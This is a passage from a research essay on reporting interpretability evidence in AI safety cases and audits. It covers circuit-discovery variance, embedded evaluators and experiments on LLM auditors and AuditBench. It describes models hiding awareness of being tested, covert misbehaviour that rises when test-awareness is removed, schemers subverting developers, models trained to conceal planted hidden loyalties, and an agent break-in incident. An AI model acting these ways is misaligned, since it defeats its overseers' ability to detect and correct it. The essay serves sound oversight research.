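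In the largest model, only 21% to 27% of the edges appeared in all three circuits from the same condition. But when the researchers tested a circuit on the data used to find another circuit from the same condition, its accuracy hardly changed. Across the five models, the ratio of the two accuracies averaged between 0.99 and 1.02.

Bayat Makou and colleagues then examined which edges the circuits shared. The edges found in all five conditions were not enough by themselves, and kept only 14% of the full circuit's accuracy in the largest model. Adding the edges found in three or four conditions recovered at least 99% of the missing accuracy in every model except the smallest. The shared edges included the heads already known to perform copying. Edges unique to one condition had 0% accuracy on their own.

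They also checked that their tests could detect a real difference. They trained small models to follow two rules, one requiring copying from the prompt and the other requiring a memorised answer. In six models they confirmed by ablation that the rules relied on different components, and their circuit analysis then detected the difference.

If Mahale's circuits were similar, the high flip rate could mostly reflect different descriptions of one mechanism. Mahale replies that circuits with the same mechanism should get the same prompts right and wrong. Pairs of circuits were both right or both wrong on 60% of prompts, but Cohen's kappa was 0.015, barely above the level expected by chance.

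Kappa is needed here because accurate circuits agree often even if their errors are unrelated. Two circuits that each get 95% of prompts right, with independent errors, will agree on

0.95² + 0.05² = 90.5%

of prompts. As Mahale's circuits grew, their agreement rose from 52% to 92%, but kappa never exceeded 0.047 at any size.

The same calculation weakens one of Bayat Makou and colleagues' supporting results. In their four larger models, pairs of circuits agreed on 78% to 93% of examples. The circuits' average accuracies ranged from 88% to 96%, so independent errors alone would produce agreement of about 79% to 92%. The shared edges and the transfer tests are better evidence that the circuits have a common mechanism.

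Mahale's low kappa is inconclusive too. Two circuits could include the same mechanism but omit different supporting connections, and would then fail on different prompts. Many of the circuits also performed badly, so their disagreement is weak evidence that good circuits would disagree. Accuracy ranged from 51% to 95%, and on this task 51% is close to guessing if it measures how often the circuit ranks the right name above the wrong one. A third of the analyses produced circuits with only 10 edges. By contrast, every circuit from Bayat Makou and colleagues' four larger models kept at least 80% of its model's accuracy.

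Mahale had also predicted that the filed statements would differ more than the circuits' behaviour. Overall they did, by more than the registered margin of 10 percentage points: 73.2% of pairs had different statements, while the circuits in a pair differed on 39.7% of prompts. But the gap fell short of that margin at six of the ten circuit sizes, and at five of those six, behaviour differed more than the statements did. Mahale published both the overall result and the results by size, and warned that the overall figure alone would mislead.

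A fairer comparison would use circuits of equal size that all perform well. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) matches circuits by size, tests them on unseen prompts, and scores each by how closely its answers match the intact model's, including the model's mistakes. Even this may not identify a single circuit. The forum post *How far can observation take us* reports that inputs and outputs alone could not distinguish competing circuits, even on inputs far outside the training data. Researchers would also have to intervene on the circuits' internal steps.

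The objection gives a company filing a safety case some reason to change its claim. "The model finds an earlier match and copies the word that followed" may hold under another analyst's settings even if "the circuit is small and lies in the late layers" does not. Claims about the algorithm can also remain true when the model changes. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024) tracked circuits in Pythia models through 300 billion tokens of training and at sizes up to 2.8 billion parameters, and found that the algorithms stayed stable even as individual components changed. However, a developer that monitors or ablates particular components also needs the more detailed claim about those components to hold.

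### Where the variation comes from

Some of the disagreement between analysts would remain even if none of them made mistakes. In tiny networks, researchers have listed every possible circuit and found several that reproduce the behaviour without error. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) extended this work to pretrained language models from three families by testing every subset of a small group of neurons. Zero ablation and resample ablation gave completely different results for the same neurons. Alternative explanations were common when a model's confidence in its answer was low, and less common when it was high. A developer could report the model's confidence on the prompts studied, since an explanation based on high-confidence answers is more likely to be the only one.

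Circuit discovery also adds errors. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) traced these through the whole process in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*. They first measured the exact effect of each edge in GPT-2 small on one prompt at a time, and it varied widely between prompts. Faster approximate methods added more noise. Researchers then average the scores and keep the edges above a cutoff, so a slight change in an edge's score can determine whether it is included in the circuit. When the team changed several settings at once, they got many different circuits for a task in which GPT-2 small compares years.

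Méloux and colleagues recommend bootstrapping, which means sampling the original prompts with replacement to create many new datasets and repeating the analysis on each. They used 100 datasets. A developer could report, for example, that one edge appeared in 97 of the 100 circuits and another in 12.

Bootstrapping cannot detect every problem, because it resamples the same prompts. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) separates the variation caused by redrawing prompts from the variation caused by rephrasing them. It introduces a discovery method that reduces the first kind, but finds that rephrasing often produces a different circuit. A developer therefore has to both redraw and rephrase the prompts, and report how the circuit changes.

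Analysts can also agree because their software makes the same arbitrary choice. In *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, Sheng and Fu (2026) trained models to predict the next step of simple logical proofs, then compared the ten most important attention heads in an ordinary model with those in a model whose weights were mostly zero. The two sets overlapped heavily, but many heads had tied scores and the software always broke ties in the same way. When Sheng and Fu broke ties at random, the overlap fell sharply.

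Suppose 40 heads tie for ten places in a circuit. If the software always picks the ten with the lowest index numbers, two unrelated models will appear to share all ten. If it picked at random, they would share two or three on average. A developer that cites matching circuits as evidence of a common mechanism should therefore report how many components tied and how it chose among them.

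## What auditors ask for and how they use interpretability evidence

An outside auditor with access to a model's internals could rerun a developer's circuit analysis with different settings, or check how the software broke ties, but few auditors have had that access. According to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), until recently outside testers often saw only the final version of a model, shortly before release. Apollo argues that such tests could not have caught incidents like the break-in by OpenAI agents at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, because the problem arose much earlier in development.

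In September 2026, the heads of several frontier AI companies committed to hosting embedded evaluators, independent reviewers who work inside a company with much the same access as its employees. Evaluators and researchers have since set out the conditions they want, and they say much more about access than about how to report a finding from a model's internals.

### Access to a model's internals

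Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), written with the auditing institute AVERI, makes the most specific requests. It asks developers to give outside evaluators the model's activations and any steering tools they use to make the model less aware of being tested. More generally, it asks that outside evaluators get access equivalent to what the company's own evaluators relied on, unless the company can show that outsiders don't need it. An outside team could then repeat a steering experiment like Anthropic's and add the random-vector control itself.

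Apollo wants this access because models increasingly recognise tests. In a joint project with OpenAI, researchers edited the written reasoning of OpenAI's o3 model. Its rate of covert misbehaviour rose from 13.2% to 24.2% when they removed passages in which the model suspected a test, and fell from 24.5% to 18.6% when they inserted such passages. Editing the reasoning works only if the model writes its suspicion down. Apollo cites Anthropic's analysis of Mythos Preview, which found a 6.5% rate of unwritten awareness of being tested, compared with 0.8% for written awareness.

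The 6.5% came from probes and a tool that puts activations into words, so it is only as reliable as they are. Apollo also argues that training changes a model's outputs more easily than it suppresses signals in the activations, but does not measure the difference.

More than 100 researchers and organisation leaders, including Geoffrey Hinton, signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). The open letter calls for independent evaluators, more than one evaluation organisation per company, openness about methods and findings, and protection from retaliation. Evaluators would have the same access as senior staff who do comparable risk assessments, including access to model internals wherever the company's own assessors use them. Companies could redact reports only for a limited time and for listed reasons such as security and privacy, whereas Anthropic could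 have vetoed METR's October review altogether. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends continuous assessments, with detailed public reports at least every quarter.

### Claims that an auditor can check

An auditor with full access still has to decide what to look for. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators start from the developer's safety claims and try to verify or falsify each one. It covers the risk that people lose control of a scheming model. The next day, Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) listed four claims that a developer must be able to make with confidence:

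1. Training did not give the model an incentive to subvert its developer.
2. Strong evaluations and red teaming suggest that the model has no propensity for subversion.
3. The model never attempted subversion while the company was using it internally.
4. The developer would detect subversive reasoning.

Interpretability is most directly relevant to the last claim. Apollo asks for models whose reasoning stays legible, so a developer could support the claim with the model's written reasoning alone. But if a model can plan without writing the plan down, the developer also needs evidence from its activations. The third claim depends on the fourth, because logs that show no attempt are reassuring only if someone would have noticed one.

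Ajeya Cotra, who writes about AI risk on the blog Planned Obsolescence, doubts that the field is ready for this kind of audit. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), published a few days before Apollo's principles, she writes that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" may be premature, because companies do not make structured, standardised claims about risk that anyone can cleanly verify or falsify. There is also no settled method for measuring whether a model would try to undermine human control, and a good score on an alignment benchmark may mean only that the model learned in training to do well on it.

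Apollo's list partly answers this objection by proposing standard claims, but some are easier to check than others. A single confirmed attempt would disprove the third claim, although no search could fully verify it. The second claim is much harder to disprove, because developers and auditors could disagree for a long time about which evaluations count as "strong".

Interpretability claims have the same problem. An auditor cannot test the statement that interpretability work "increased confidence" in a model. Suppose the developer instead writes that a probe, with its threshold fixed on 1 March, flags at least 80% of sabotage transcripts built by an outside team and no more than one ordinary transcript in 10,000. If that claim were false, an auditor could show it in a few days. But the claim would cover only staged sabotage, so it would not address Cotra's deeper concern that nobody knows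 how to get from such results to a bound on the real risk.

That concern is a reason to be cautious about the word "verified", but not to delay setting reporting rules. In an earlier essay, *Science and speculation* (2026), Cotra compares scientific norms to a court's rules of evidence. Norms such as preregistration and reproducibility matter because they are easier for others to check than a researcher's personal virtue.

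Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) announces a four-month trial of Apollo's approach, in which six of its staff will work inside OpenAI and examine four areas that match the four claims. OpenAI has agreed to let Apollo publicly explain the conditions and limits of the work. The pilot amounts to about 24 person-months, but readers will also need to know what the team examined, as with Anthropic's person-weeks.

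### Templates for audits and evaluations

Researchers have also proposed general templates for reporting tests of AI systems. In *Audit Cards*, Staufer, Yang and colleagues (2025) ask auditors to state who they are, what they evaluated and how, what access and resources they had, who chose and paid them, and who reviewed the work. They also ask auditors to justify their choices and state their assumptions and limitations.

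The access item is the closest to interpretability, since auditors must say whether they had black-box or white-box access, and whether the model's safeguards were on. Of the 25 papers that Staufer and colleagues reviewed for the template, ten treated access as a central point. Evaluation reports rarely cover it. The team scored 20 reports on frontier systems, published between 2023 and 2025, giving 0 for no information on an item, 1 for minimal information and 2 for a full account:

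| Item | Average score out of 2 |
|---|---|
| Limitations | 1.30 |
| What the auditors evaluated | 1.25 |
| How they evaluated it | 1.15 |
| Who the auditors were | 0.75 |
| Assumptions | 0.56 |
| Access and resources | 0.35 |
| Selection and payment of auditors | 0.15 |

Seven reports gave minimal information about access, 13 gave none, and no report gave a full account. A report could have earned full marks by stating that its auditors had little access, so the low scores reflect missing disclosure rather than restricted access. Readers of most of these reports could not tell whether the auditors could examine the model's internals.

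An auditor who followed the template would disclose white-box access but might not disclose details that matter to a finding, such as the threshold or the number of features examined. Staufer and colleagues refer auditors to the literature on the type of test they are running for details of method. This works for benchmarks, which have published lists of best practices, but interpretability has no agreed list.

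*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) argues that forms like this fail because filling them in is extra work. Its system instead collects published information automatically, and covered 5,816 models, 635 benchmarks and about 102,000 results. In 96.5% of cases, the published result lacked at least one basic setting needed to reproduce it. For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a score. In about half the groups where several organisations had reported on the same measure, their scores differed by more than the system's 5% threshold.

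The framework's main categories include no items about internal evidence, but one of its ideas would transfer well. It gives each score a path that shows exactly what the score measures. For example, the path for GPT-5's reported score of 0.994 on the mathematics benchmark MATH specifies a 500-question version, then the advanced questions within it, then accuracy as the measure. A similar path for a feature might list the exact model version, the layer, the dictionary, the feature's number and the set of prompts. Two teams who both reported on a "deception feature" could then see whether they meant the same one.

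Automatic collection can gather only published information, which limits its use for interpretability. Reuel and colleagues deliberately leave out steps that seldom leave a public trace, such as pilot runs. The number of features a team examined and rejected often leaves no public trace either, so the team would have to record it.

*What information should AI evaluators share?* is guidance from ISED, the Canadian ministry that houses the Canadian AI Safety Institute. It says evaluators should disclose, at a minimum, the test's purpose and method, the model and its settings, the limits and statistical uncertainty of the results, and any conflicts of interest. The guidance does not mention model internals, but much of it applies to them. For example, if one language model scores another's answers, evaluators should give the scoring model's version and prompt and say how far people checked its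 judgements. Interpretability researchers could report the same details for automatically written feature labels.

The guidance also advises evaluators to withhold test questions that might end up in a later model's training data and details that would help attackers. A developer has similar reasons not to publish every prompt it uses to test a deception monitor. ISED suggests describing how the data were made, giving synthetic examples, and sharing the sensitive material only with trusted bodies. The public version of a safety case could then omit the prompts while an auditor checks them.

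| Source | Item closest to internal evidence |
|---|---|
| Apollo Research, on white-box access | Access to activations and to the developer's steering tools |
| AI Evaluator Forum | The same tools and data as senior staff who assess risk |
| Staufer and colleagues | Whether the auditors had black-box or white-box access |
| Reuel and colleagues | None named in the main categories |
| ISED | None |

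### Sixty policy passages and ten kinds of evidence

An auditor who receives internal evidence may still use it badly. *White Box Evidence Packages for Policy Audit Reports* (Yoo, 2026) tested this by keeping the audit task the same and changing only the evidence supplied.

The 60 cases were passages from laws and other documents about AI governance, including the EU AI Act and Chinese rules on recommendation algorithms. The auditor was a language model, Qwen 2.5 7B. For each passage, it had to write a report identifying the policy issues, such as who must do what, and citing the evidence for each finding. Under its instructions, the auditor had to treat the passage as the main source of truth and cite only evidence that directly supported a finding.

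The internal evidence came from a second model, Gemma 2 2B. Yoo ran each passage through Gemma and recorded its activations with four tools:

- A sparse autoencoder listed the active features, with their labels and the words that activated them.
- The logit lens translated activations in the middle layers into the words they pointed towards.
- A steering test measured how Gemma's predicted next words changed when Yoo added a direction associated with legal duties and risk.
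- An "activation explanation" turned some of the sparse autoencoder results into a sentence about what the activations might mean.

The last tool only rewords the output of the first, so an auditor who cites both may appear to have two independent sources when there is only one.

Yoo then assembled ten kinds of evidence package. One contained only the passage. Another added surface evidence, mainly sentences that a program had selected from the passage for containing words such as "risk" or "compliance". Four packages each contained the output of one tool, and another gave the sparse autoencoder's automatic labels without human revision. The combined package included all four tools, and the hybrid package added surface evidence to the combined one. The final package was a shuffled control. Ten packages for each of 60 passages made 600 reports.

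Five people took part in the review. Before seeing any reports, reviewers wrote a brief for each passage setting out what a good report should contain. They then scored the 240 reports from the four most important conditions, from 1 to 5, on whether the report was correct, whether it tied its claims to the text of the passage (grounding), whether it would help an auditor, and how badly it misused internal evidence:

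| Evidence package | Correctness | Grounding | Usefulness | Misuse (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surface evidence | 4.68 | 4.52 | 4.68 | 1.00 |
| Combined internal evidence | 4.60 | 3.25 | 4.00 | 2.50 |
| Hybrid | 4.70 | 4.50 | 4.92 | 2.13 |
| Shuffled internal evidence | 3.63 | 2.67 | 2.63 | 5.00 |

Grounding was worse with the combined package than with surface evidence in 53 of the 60 cases and better in none. The combined-package reports still looked better supported because they averaged 10.13 citations, compared with 3.87 for surface evidence. Correctness barely changed because the auditor could still read the passage, so a reader who checked only the conclusions would have missed the difference in grounding.

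The citation count is a doubtful measure even of how much evidence the auditor used. The surface packages averaged 3.27 items, fewer than the 3.87 citations per report, so the count apparently includes repeated citations of the same item.

The hybrid package gave the most useful reports, but its advantage over surface evidence was small: it did better in 17 cases, tied in 40 and did worse in three. Yoo suggests that quotations from the passage kept the reports on track and that the internal evidence contributed less. This is plausible, but the hybrid package also contained about seven times as many items as the surface one, so the experiment cannot show which difference mattered. Misuse was higher with the hybrid package than with surface evidence in all 60 cases.

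### The wrong evidence in the right format

For the shuffled control, Yoo paired each passage with the combined internal evidence from a different passage, so the evidence could not support a finding about the passage being audited. The package looked normal, and the auditor did not know about the swap.

The auditor cited it an average of 9.65 times per report, almost as often as the real evidence. Reviewers gave 39 of the 60 reports scores of at least 4 for both correctness and misuse. The auditor warned that the evidence was weak in only three of those 39 reports, and named an internal tool in only one.

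One passage contained two Chinese rules, one requiring officials who inspect recommendation algorithms to keep what they learn confidential and another letting people file complaints. With the shuffled package, the auditor correctly described the confidentiality duty but cited features about transparency that came from another passage. Reviewers gave the report 4 for correctness and 5 for misuse.

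A report with only surface evidence was almost guaranteed a misuse score of 1, because it had no internal evidence to misuse. With the shuffled package, any reliance on internal evidence was misuse. The auditor could have avoided a score of 5 by ignoring the package, but it received a 5 in all 60 cases.

The auditor seems to have chosen evidence that was easy to read. With the combined package, it cited 93.2% of the sparse autoencoder items, which had short labels such as "transparency", but only 3.1% of the steering items. With the shuffled package, it cited 95.9% of the sparse autoencoder items. The ratio of the two rates is about 0.97, so the auditor's citation of a sparse autoencoder item is almost no evidence that the item was relevant.

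Yoo also looked for causal evidence by using activation patching on simple multiple-choice questions about the strength of a legal duty and about who holds authority. On questions about duties, patching the last word of the prompt at layers 7 and 8 restored about 20% and 14% of Gemma's preference for the right answer, both above a threshold based on random locations. No location passed the threshold on questions about authority, and none passed on questions about duties when Yoo rephrased the prompt. The main results rest on only six pairs of questions of each type, but they don't support the broad labels that the reports cited freely.

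### How far Yoo's result applies

Both models were small, and Qwen 2.5 7B dates from 2024. A frontier model or a human expert might notice that a feature was unrelated to the passage. Yoo tested only one auditor and one prompt, and did not test whether people would be fooled. The 60 passages came from only 11 documents, which limited their variety.

The task matters even more. An auditor can understand a law by reading it, so Gemma's activations add little. But in an audit for hidden goals, a model's internals may be the best evidence available, so the experiment cannot show that internal evidence makes safety audits worse. It may even understate the danger of irrelevant evidence, because an auditor looking for hidden goals has no text to check the conclusion against.

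The human scores were also uncertain. On a subset of 20 cases, two reviewers agreed well on misuse (weighted kappa 0.88) but less on grounding (0.50) and correctness (0.25). One reviewer's average grounding score was about half a point higher than the other's. The fall in grounding from 4.52 to 3.25 is more than twice that gap and occurred in nearly every case, so scoring differences alone are unlikely to explain it. The small differences in correctness between the first three packages mean very little.

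### Planted flaws in AuditBench

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) provides an auditing task on which internal evidence could help. It contains 56 language models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as a secret political loyalty, and each trained not to admit to it. An AI agent investigated the models with different sets of tools. A similar comparison between two human teams would show how much interpretability adds to Anthropic's audits.

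White-box tools helped in some cases, but the agent did best with black-box tools, particularly those that used another model to generate varied prompts. Some tools produced good evidence when the designers tested them in isolation but did not help the agent find the planted behaviour. Models were easier to audit when the designers had planted the behaviour by training on synthetic documents rather than on demonstrations.

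Yoo's auditor relied on irrelevant evidence, and the AuditBench agent sometimes failed to benefit from relevant evidence, so testing the tool alone would have given a poor idea of either audit's quality. A developer who reports that a tool reveals the right clue in 70% of models should also report how often auditors identify the flaw with and without the tool.

### Making irrelevant evidence visible

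Yoo's software checked that every citation referred to an item in the package. All the shuffled reports could pass this check because the items existed, although they belonged to another case. But the sparse autoencoder items also included the words that had activated each feature, so a program could have searched the passage for those words and flagged items whose text did not appear there. This search would miss mismatches involving common words such as "shall", but would usually catch those involving longer phrases.

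An interpretability report for a safety case can allow the same check by giving, for each item of evidence, the exact model version, the transcript, and the position in the transcript where the researchers recorded the activation. An auditor with access to the model could then rerun a sample and check that the activations match. OpenAI also considers evaluation reports most useful when they state which claim the test was designed to support. Each item of evidence from model internals should likewise be linked to a particular sentence in the argument. If a section ends with a list of 20 features, readers have to guess which conclusion each one supports.

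Readers need to know whether an item of internal evidence changed the conclusion, as well as whether it comes from the right transcript. To test this, the developer or auditor could write the assessment three times: without internal evidence, with the real evidence, and with evidence from another model or transcript. If the conclusion and stated confidence are the same each time, the internal evidence contributed nothing, and they should say so in the report. Whoever writes the three versions must not know which evidence is real. This is easier to arrange with a language model or several people than with one person, who would remember the first version.

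An auditor could also mix decoys into the evidence and publish, in one line, how many real items and decoys a reviewer cited. Suppose a package contains 40 real items and 10 decoys from an unrelated transcript. A reviewer who cites 20 real items and five decoys has cited half of each, which is no better than choosing at random. If the reviewer had cited 20 real items and no decoys, readers would have much better reason to trust the selection.

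To test a claim that a "sabotage" feature stayed inactive throughout a suspicious session, the reader needs a record of the feature's activations in sessions where sabotage is known to have occurred. Decoys cannot be used to test this claim.
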